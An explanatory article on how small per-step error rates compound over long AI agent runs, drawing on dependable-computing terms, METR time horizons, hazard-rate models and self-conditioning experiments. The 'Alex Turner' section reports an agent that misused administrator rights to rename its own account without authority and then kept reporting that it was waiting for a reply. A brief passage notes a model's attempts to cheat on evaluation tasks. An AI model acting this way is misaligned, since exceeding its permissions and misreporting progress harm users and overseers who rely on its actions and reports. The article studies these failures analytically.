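# How small error rates compound in long AI agent runs with irreversible actions

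## Agents, steps and errors

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a program trained to produce text, works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web, filling in forms or sending messages. Agents now carry out tasks that take dozens or hundreds of actions, often with nobody watching each one. Every action has some chance of being wrong. A chance small enough to ignore for a single action can add up to a large chance that a long run fails, and some actions, such as a payment or an email, have effects that outlast the task. Researchers who study this problem take much of their vocabulary from dependable computing, the branch of computer engineering concerned with systems that people have good reason to trust.

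### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, usually called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model. The model answers with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model sends a final message.

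A *step* is one action and its result. A *run*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task.

An error can persist through the loop because each new prompt in Codex contains the whole previous prompt, word for word, with the latest result added at the end. If the model misreads a file at step 5, its mistaken conclusion is normally still part of the input at step 50. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, and an agent could fill it because, as Bolin notes, it could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request. When the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation of what has happened so far, which may not keep the detail that would have exposed the mistake.

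The model also ends the loop, by producing a closing message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" (Bolin's example). The basic loop does not check whether the file exists.

Papers define "agent" differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses the word for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. The wider definition is more useful for judging whether a whole run succeeds, because the harness can fail too.

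### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday speech, "error" can mean a cause, a wrong state of affairs or a bad outcome. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, gave each of these its own word. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the part of the system that users see, and so never cause a failure.

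Suppose an agent has to send meeting invitations and misreads the date in a spreadsheet. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong date in the agent's context is the error. The failure occurs only when the invitations go out with that date. If the agent reopens the spreadsheet before writing the invitations, notices the difference and corrects the date, the error is gone. This is *recovery*, which means noticing an error and removing its effects before it makes the run fail.

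Wang and colleagues tie an agent's failure to the specification of its task, which includes the desired result, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent is authorized to take, and a budget. An agent can therefore deliver what the user wanted and still fail. If it discloses confidential data along the way, that is a safety failure whatever the final answer. A malformed tool call that the agent notices and repairs is an error but not a failure.

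Harmless errors are common enough that researchers have to decide how to treat them. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, leaves out mistakes that the agent corrects itself and that don't affect the outcome, such as a command with bad syntax that it then fixes. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers 1,000 runs on 200 tasks, and the successful runs in all four of its task sets include incorrect steps.

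The failed runs in that collection have a higher proportion of incorrect steps, and *AgentProcessBench* concludes from this that runs fail through an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single wrong action. The higher proportion doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a single mistake could also produce it. *Aegis* describes cascades in which one early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, makes every later step incorrect. The data do show that a run can contain wrong steps and still succeed. The *per-step error rate*, the probability that a given step is wrong, is therefore not enough to determine the probability that a run fails. That also depends on how often the agent recovers and how many later steps a wrong step makes incorrect.

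### What "length" means

Longer runs offer more chances to go wrong, but "longer" can refer to several different quantities.

The most obvious measure of a run's length is the number of steps. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines length as the number of times the agent goes around its loop, and separately defines cost as the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the agent consumes. The two measures can rank agents differently. In the runs collected for *ReCast* (2026), failed runs by the model GPT-4o averaged 32.0 steps, compared with 21.6 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but GPT-4o used fewer tokens, about 8,000 compared with 10,600 for DeepSeek.

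Studies define a step differently, so an error rate per step from one study can't simply be applied to another. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, counts each query to the model as a step. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how directly agents reach their goals, counts each access to the environment, and a single model reply can trigger several of these.

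Clock time is a separate measure of a run's length. Wang and colleagues contrast Vending-Bench with RE-Bench. Vending-Bench simulates a vending business, and its runs exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks with clock-time budgets of up to eight hours. Both benchmarks involve long runs, but they strain an agent in different ways.

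Human working time is how long a person would need to do a task. It is the basis for an agent's *time horizon*, which Chen and colleagues define as the length of task, in human time, that the agent can complete at a fixed rate of reliability, such as 50%. This length doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so an agent might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or spend all night on a ten-minute one.

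The last measure is the number of *external effects*, which are changes an agent makes outside its own memory, for instance in a database, an account or another person's inbox. An agent that reads a hundred web pages and writes a summary for itself takes about a hundred steps with no external effects, while a bank transfer is one step with one external effect. This count is probably a better guide to how much harm a run can do than all the other measures.

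### Steps needed and steps taken

Mistakes complicate step counts because they add steps. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, and point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Judging by run length alone would then make a short task done badly look like a long one.

Measuring the gap requires knowing the fewest steps that could complete the task, which nobody knows for most real tasks. *DetourBench* uses tasks small enough for a program to find the shortest solution by exhaustive search. Five models attempted 25 such tasks three times each. For successful runs, the minimum number of actions divided by the number taken averaged between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the model. Successful runs thus took very roughly an eighth to a quarter more actions than necessary.

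Not all of that excess is error. The search program sees the whole map in advance, while the agent has to explore, so it can reasonably take an extra step by opening the wrong one of two similar-looking records first. The same is true of failed runs. Of 99 failures, 95 used up their budget of 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, yet only 7.6% of the actions in failed runs were invalid or duplicates. Half of the runs that exhausted the budget were within about three actions of the goal. *DetourBench* also has a category for runs in which the agent commits irreversibly to a wrong answer, and it records no remaining distance for these because no number of further actions would lead to success.

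Outside such small worlds, researchers can only compare the lengths of failed and successful runs. In *ReCast*, failed runs average 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 coding agents on 500 software bugs and found that failed runs were longer for every agent, by between 14% and 112%. Hard bugs take more steps whatever the outcome, and agents fail on them more often, so this pattern is not strong evidence that mistakes lengthen runs. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared agents on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, the difference reversed. Successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

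A plausible reason is that some extra steps are useful. The more successful agents in that study read more code before their first edit and generally spent more of the run on testing. Giving up early can also make failed runs shorter than successful ones, as happened in one of the four task sets of *AgentProcessBench*, where models tended to quit when a task was difficult.

Neither comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates* isolates the effect of a mistake. To do that, one would want to run the same agent on the same task many times, with and without the mistake. It seems safe to say that mistakes and repairs add steps, and that one can't determine from the step count alone how many steps were mistakes.

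### The "Alex Turner" run

One real run, from the logs of TheAgentCompany, shows how far these measures can diverge. In TheAgentCompany, the agent works with actual office software (a chat program, a code repository, shared files), and language models play its colleagues. Wang and colleagues use the run as an example throughout their study, which otherwise annotates failed runs from other collections.

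The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the chat program and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

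Xu and colleagues had earlier described what looks like the same incident, under the heading "Deceiving oneself". They wrote that the agent could not find the right person, so it renamed another user as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues report that the agent renamed its own account, which is an even stranger shortcut because taking Alex's name brings the agent no closer to knowing what Alex knows.

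Wang and colleagues, using the terms of dependable computing, locate the fault in the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory. This led to errors in two places. The company's user records now contained a false name, and after the misdirected message, the agent's context wrongly recorded that Alex had received the question. The loop fed this second error back to the model at every turn. The agent's observations twice contained evidence that something was wrong, but it didn't react either time. The task failed because the agent never obtained the repository. The rename was a separate failure because the agent had no authority to change user records, and it would have been one even if the right Alex had answered promptly.

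The log of the run records 98 actions and 201 events. Only two of the actions, the rename and the message, changed anything outside the agent. Most of the others were turns of waiting, each of which was reasonable on its own, since a sensible person also waits after asking a colleague a question. The error rate therefore depends on whether waiting counts as an error. Counting only the rename and the message gives two errors in 98 actions, or about 2%, while adding every turn of waiting gives 83, or about 85%. The first count is more useful for finding where the run went wrong.

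The two external effects also differ from everything else in the run because restoring the agent would not repair them. If an engineer had restored a saved copy of its state from just before the rename, the false belief would have vanished, but the account would still have had the wrong name and the message would still have been in the wrong person's inbox. This did little harm because the message was a harmless question and the company is a simulation that its builders can reset. If an agent in a real company made the same kind of mistake with a file of salaries, nobody could reset the company to undo it.

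The first question about a long run is how small error rates compound over a hundred or a thousand steps, given that agents repair some of their mistakes and build on others. The second is what changes when a wrong action cannot be undone.

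## The simplest model: independent errors at a constant rate

Suppose a task requires N steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, it has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps, a 37% chance of getting through 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000.

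Engineers used this calculation long before AI agents existed. In reliability engineering, a *series system* works only if every component works, like an old string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb fails. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities. This rule is often called Lusser's law, after the German missile engineer Robert Lusser. A missile with thousands of very reliable parts can still be unreliable, and the formula treats the steps of an agent run like those parts.

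### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on three assumptions: the steps are independent, the error rate is constant, and the agent never recovers from a mistake.

Errors are independent if getting one step wrong doesn't change the chance of getting another wrong. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, measured over many runs of 100 steps. If its errors are independent, 37% of its runs will be free of mistakes. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every run, the error rate is still 1%, but no run is free of mistakes. The rate is also 1% if the agent gets every step wrong in one run out of a hundred and makes no mistakes in the others, and then 99% of runs are free of mistakes. One therefore can't infer much about long runs from an average error rate without also knowing how the errors cluster.

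A constant rate means that p is the same for every step, early or late, easy or hard. If the steps differ, the run's chance of success is the product of their separate probabilities of success. For example, if 99 steps are 99.9% accurate and one is 50% accurate, the run succeeds 45% of the time. Making the 99 good steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, while making the bad step as accurate as the others would raise it to 90%. The average accuracy of all the steps would not show this difference.

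The model assumes no recovery, so one wrong step fails the run whatever the agent does afterwards. In the terms of dependable computing, p^N is the probability of a run without errors, but users care about runs without failures. Successful runs often contain wrong steps, so p^N underestimates the success rate of any agent that repairs some of its mistakes, provided the other two assumptions hold.

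### How long a run can be

The formula also works in reverse. Given a target success rate s, the longest feasible run has a length H such that p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln s / ln p.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression but rounds it up, because it defines the horizon as the first step at which success drops below the target. The table below rounds to the nearest step. Its figures are illustrative and were computed from the model, not measured on any agent.

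| Accuracy per step (p) | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 14 | 4 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

People usually interpret these numbers pessimistically. If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand steps and its user wants 99% of runs to succeed, the runs can be only 10 steps long. For 100-step runs, the same target requires an error rate of about one in 10,000.

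Sinha and colleagues stress the opposite reading, that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the feasible length. When p is close to 1, ln p is approximately −(1 − p), so H is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p). Halving the error rate roughly doubles the feasible length, and cutting it to a tenth makes the length about ten times greater. For the 50% horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, so a benchmark of single steps would show slowing progress even though the feasible length doubled each time.

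In one of their tests, models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single reply, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's error rate per step would have been about a fifth of Claude's. Both rates would have been well below 1%, so a test of single steps would hardly have distinguished the two models.

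Whether a gain in accuracy counts as small depends on how it is measured. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step adds less than one percentage point, but it eliminates nine out of every ten errors. The formula doesn't show how hard that is to achieve, but it does show that the agent could then complete runs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

### METR's time horizon

The model is hard to apply to real agents because, for most tasks, nobody knows how many steps are necessary. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human.

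METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded; for the rest, METR uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task in six independent runs. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's success rate from task length, and the 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people.

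The most recent values available for each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded it on October 6, 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Range for 50% | Range for 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min | 6.0 |
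| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h | 5.6 |

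The strongest current models are newer than any of these. METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not state the success rate behind the work-week figure.

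The horizon estimates are much less precise than they look. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. In June, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but considered neither figure robust. The human task times are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change the doubling time.

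The tasks are also tidier than most work. Faisal describes an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real-world tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that the series-system model carries over to human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. In other words, the *hazard rate*, the probability of failing next given that the run has not failed yet, stays the same throughout. Success then declines with length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and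 the 50% horizon, T50, is the agent's half-life:

probability of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t / T50).

This is p^N with human minutes in place of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data from March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per human minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. One advantage of the model is that nobody has to decide what counts as a step, because an hour-long task has the same probability of success as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

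To check the constant-hazard model, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's own curves and others worse. Ord judged the fit about equally good overall and preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. This was not a formal statistical test, and Ord called for one. Ord also checked the model's prediction that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

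Under this model, the 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, or about 1/69 of it, however good the agent is. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by roughly ten. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, so its horizon would be about 15 minutes at 99% and a minute and a half at 99.9%. Reaching a given length at 99% requires about six more doublings of the horizon than reaching it at 50%. That would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, or a little over two years at the 129 days that Metavert reports for METR's more recent fit.

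No measurement confirms the figure of 1/69. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 99% horizon also depends heavily on the assumed curve. Illustrative estimates for Mythos Preview are 15 minutes with a constant error rate and about three and a half minutes with METR's type of curve, extended through the two published values.

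The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt the exponential. A constant hazard rate implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and for these six models the ratio runs from 4.3 to 10.3. The confidence intervals are wide, but every model deviates in the same direction. (Ord himself accepted in February 2026 that hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on.)

A less dramatic explanation, which Ord raised in the original essay, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a curve that falls more slowly at long lengths than any single exponential, even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. Similar averaging might explain why the people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a half-life predicts. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their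 actual rate was still above 20%. Mixing people of different ability would have this effect, and so would people being better than agents at correcting their mistakes. Ord leaves both possibilities open.

Tasks of similar length differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. The 50% success rate at the horizon thus mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly its luck on a given run. An agent's half-life is therefore not enough to predict how often it will fail at a particular job.

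Human minutes may not be a uniform unit of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 30-minute half-life would fall from 95% success to 50% over that range.

### LeCun's argument

In 2023, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, each building on the ones before it. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and that the text never returns once it has left. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Since the problem seems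 to come from how the model produces text, LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix it.

Sinha and colleagues describe the assumptions behind their horizon formula as similar to LeCun's, and the argument can be tested against the same three assumptions.

Errors in language models are clearly not independent, since each token depends on the text so far and an agent's prompt contains the record of everything it has done. This doesn't weaken LeCun's argument much. By a basic rule of probability, the chance that all n tokens are acceptable is the product of each token's chance of being acceptable given that all the earlier ones were, whether or not errors are independent. The argument only needs the conditional chance of error at each token to stay around e.

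The argument depends heavily on the error rate being constant, and it is weaker on this point. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket, leave almost no room for error, while a few involve a real decision. A wordier answer to the same question has more tokens but not necessarily more decisions, so n overstates the number of chances to go wrong. The error rate could also fall as the text goes on, for instance because the early choices are the hard ones. If it falls fast enough, the probability of success levels off above zero instead of shrinking towards it.

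Even if e is constant within an answer, it can differ between models. The formula implies that any fixed error rate limits length, but that limit could be 70 tokens or 70 million. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, released a little over a year apart, the 50% horizon rose from about one hour to about 17 hours, although METR enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. In Ord's model, this means the failure rate per human minute fell by a factor of nearly 18. These models still write one token at a time, so the error rate seems unlikely to be a fixed property of producing text this way.

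The remaining premise is that text which has gone wrong stays wrong. This is most plausible for a model that must answer in one go, with no chance to revise. An agent can run a test, read the error message and fix its code, so the relevant rate is how often it makes mistakes that it fails to repair, which may be far below e. The premise becomes plausible again when the mistake is an action like sending a payment to the wrong account, because the agent may not be able to recover the money even if it notices the error a step later.

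## Does the chance of failure rise or fall during a run?

The formula p^N gives every step the same chance of failure, but real agents may not behave so evenly. A model might get more confused as its context fills up, or it might do better once it has understood the files it is working with. To allow for both, let h_t be the hazard rate at step t. The probability that a run gets through N steps is then

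S(N) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_N).

This formula holds for any agent, because each hazard rate is calculated only from the runs that have not failed yet. If every h_t equals 1 − p, the formula becomes p^N again. Otherwise the hazard rate can rise or fall during a run, and the difference matters even between agents with the same overall success rate. The table shows three invented agents. Its last column assumes each agent's latest hazard rate continues for another 50 steps.

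| Hazard | Steps 1–50 | Steps 51–100 | Success over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| Falling | 1.9% | 0.1% | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Rising | 0.1% | 1.9% | 95% | 36% | 14% |

A benchmark of 100-step tasks would give all three agents nearly the same score. But a user of the second agent should let a run continue once it is past the start, while a user of the third should split the work into short runs.

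As Wang and colleagues note, h_t is an average over the runs that have survived so far, and an individual run's hazard can depend on its task and on what has already happened in it. The average can therefore change because the hazards of individual runs change or because the mix of surviving runs changes.

### Falling hazards in METR's data

The main evidence for a falling hazard comes from METR's measurements of success against human working time. In a blog post in January, Hamilton (2026) fitted these data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last. It adds one parameter, the shape k, to Ord's half-life formula:

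probability of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^((t / T50)^k).

When k = 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

Hamilton started from Peto's paradox, the observation that whales get cancer far less often than their number of cells would suggest. Large animals have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors, and Hamilton wondered whether larger models might also be more robust over long tasks. The estimated shape parameter was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones, and about 0.37 for the humans in METR's data. But it had no clear relation to model size. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but there was no sign that it fell more steeply.

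Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind in February 2026. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone would not have been decisive. The shape parameter convinced Ord because it was significantly below 1 for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 remained puzzling. It had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which a human-like shape would have explained perfectly, but its estimated shape was like that of other agents.

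### How little the fits reveal about 99% reliability

With the same 50% horizon, an agent whose hazard falls during a run succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon than an agent with a constant hazard. It succeeds less often on shorter tasks, because more of its failures must come early.

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, also has two parameters: the 50% horizon, T50, and the steepness, β. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for success rate p as T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The next table uses illustrative figures to compare three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The log-logistic and Weibull curves have the same 80% horizon.

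| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | On a 20-hour task | On a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 93% | 25% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 30 seconds | 1.5 hours | 84% | 35% | 20% |
| Log-logistic | 70 seconds | 1.5 hours | 84% | 38% | 27% |

The Weibull and the log-logistic are almost indistinguishable on one-hour tasks. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted real data better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others. A combined analysis slightly favored the log-logistic.

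In the table, the 99% horizons for the Weibull and the log-logistic differ by a factor of a little over two. Ord reports a much larger gap, with the Weibull's 99% horizon only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Presumably the gap is larger because Hamilton fitted each curve separately, so the two didn't have to agree at 80%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. Even if METR is right, we still don't know whether today's 99% horizon is seconds or minutes.

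There is also reason to doubt either curve this far out. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, the humans in METR's data would have a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds, which is too short to read even the first word of the instructions. A more natural explanation is that people sometimes lack the knowledge a task requires from the start, and a curve that treats every failure as an event in time has to place these failures in its first moments.

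### Mistakes planted in the history

The best-known evidence in the other direction comes from another experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which spreads their running-sum task over many turns. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model has to add that word's number to the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so the model can only make mistakes in execution.

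All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models except two with 4 billion parameters had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its average hazard was therefore at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than its first-turn accuracy would suggest.

Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn on its own. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy also fell during the run, so the model was making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

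Models might do worse because the text in front of them gets longer, or because that text contains their own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models declined less, and the very large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect. But accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, including for the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a record full of bad sums is another bad sum.

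Models trained to reason at length before answering were less affected by earlier errors. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the planted error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the same vein. The setup also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons through each turn more or less afresh, without referring back to previous answers. Deleting the earlier history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

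Self-conditioning can't affect the chance of a *first* mistake, because until then the history contains none of the model's own mistakes. If a single error ruins the run, only the effect of longer text can make the hazard rate rise. Self-conditioning matters for runs that can survive an error, since it makes a second error more likely while the first is still in the context. Sinha and colleagues report that it also occurs in more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

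Wang and colleagues report a related result for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeed 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. These failures were not planted, and a difficult file makes both the first edit and later ones more likely to fail, so the gap is weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment that one failure causes another.

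### Two studies of longer runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models in 10,664 runs on four families of synthetic tasks, including keeping account balances and following a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Success declined roughly as p^N in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that the chance of failure at each step increases during a run.

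The figures don't establish that, because Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered after their first error, and a run that has already gone wrong keeps adding wrong steps to the average. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% hazard and gets every step wrong after its first error. In 30-step runs, its accuracy would still fall from about 90% in the first third to 60% in the last. To measure the hazard at a given step, one would have to look only at runs that were correct up to that point.

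The tool-calling task offers better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of 2 and 4 links, 87% of the time on 8 and 13% of the time on 16. If the chance of failure at each link were constant, 87% over 8 links would imply about 75% over 16. But the individual figures are rough. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each. Qwen2.5-7B apparently improved from 7% on 4 links to 33% on 16. The proprietary models in the study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also far weaker than current ones.

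Shortening the context had opposite effects in Mittal's experiments and in those of Sinha and colleagues. In Mittal's, success declined faster with length when the agent saw only a summary of its state and the most recent history. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on which text is removed. In the running-sum task, the model doesn't need its old answers once it has the current total, and they may be wrong. In other tasks the history may contain work that the agent still needs.

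Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models on more realistic tasks, including fixing code, researching on the web and processing documents. They divided the 396 tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. They assumed that the "long" tasks, which take people 30 to 120 minutes, were four times as long for the agent as the short ones. The geometric formula then predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, on long tasks, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. They conclude that reliability decays faster than it would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, probably because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it.

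That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed factor of four. If length is measured by how long the tasks take humans, the long tasks are about twenty times as long as the short ones, and the formula would predict a success rate below 1%. Even with the factor of four, Qwen3 30B is an exception, because eight of the other nine models in the study's results scored above the formula's prediction. For Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, the formula predicts a drop from 73.7% to 29.5%, but the model scored 62.6%.

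The longest tasks pose a further problem for the argument. On tasks of over two hours, Qwen3 30B recovered to 34.3%. A run can't become more likely to have survived by getting longer, so the groups of tasks must differ in something besides length. Khanal and colleagues give a likely reason, which is that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

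### When a copied policy drifts

Robotics researchers worked on a version of this problem well before language-model agents existed. In *imitation learning*, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program to choose the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions.

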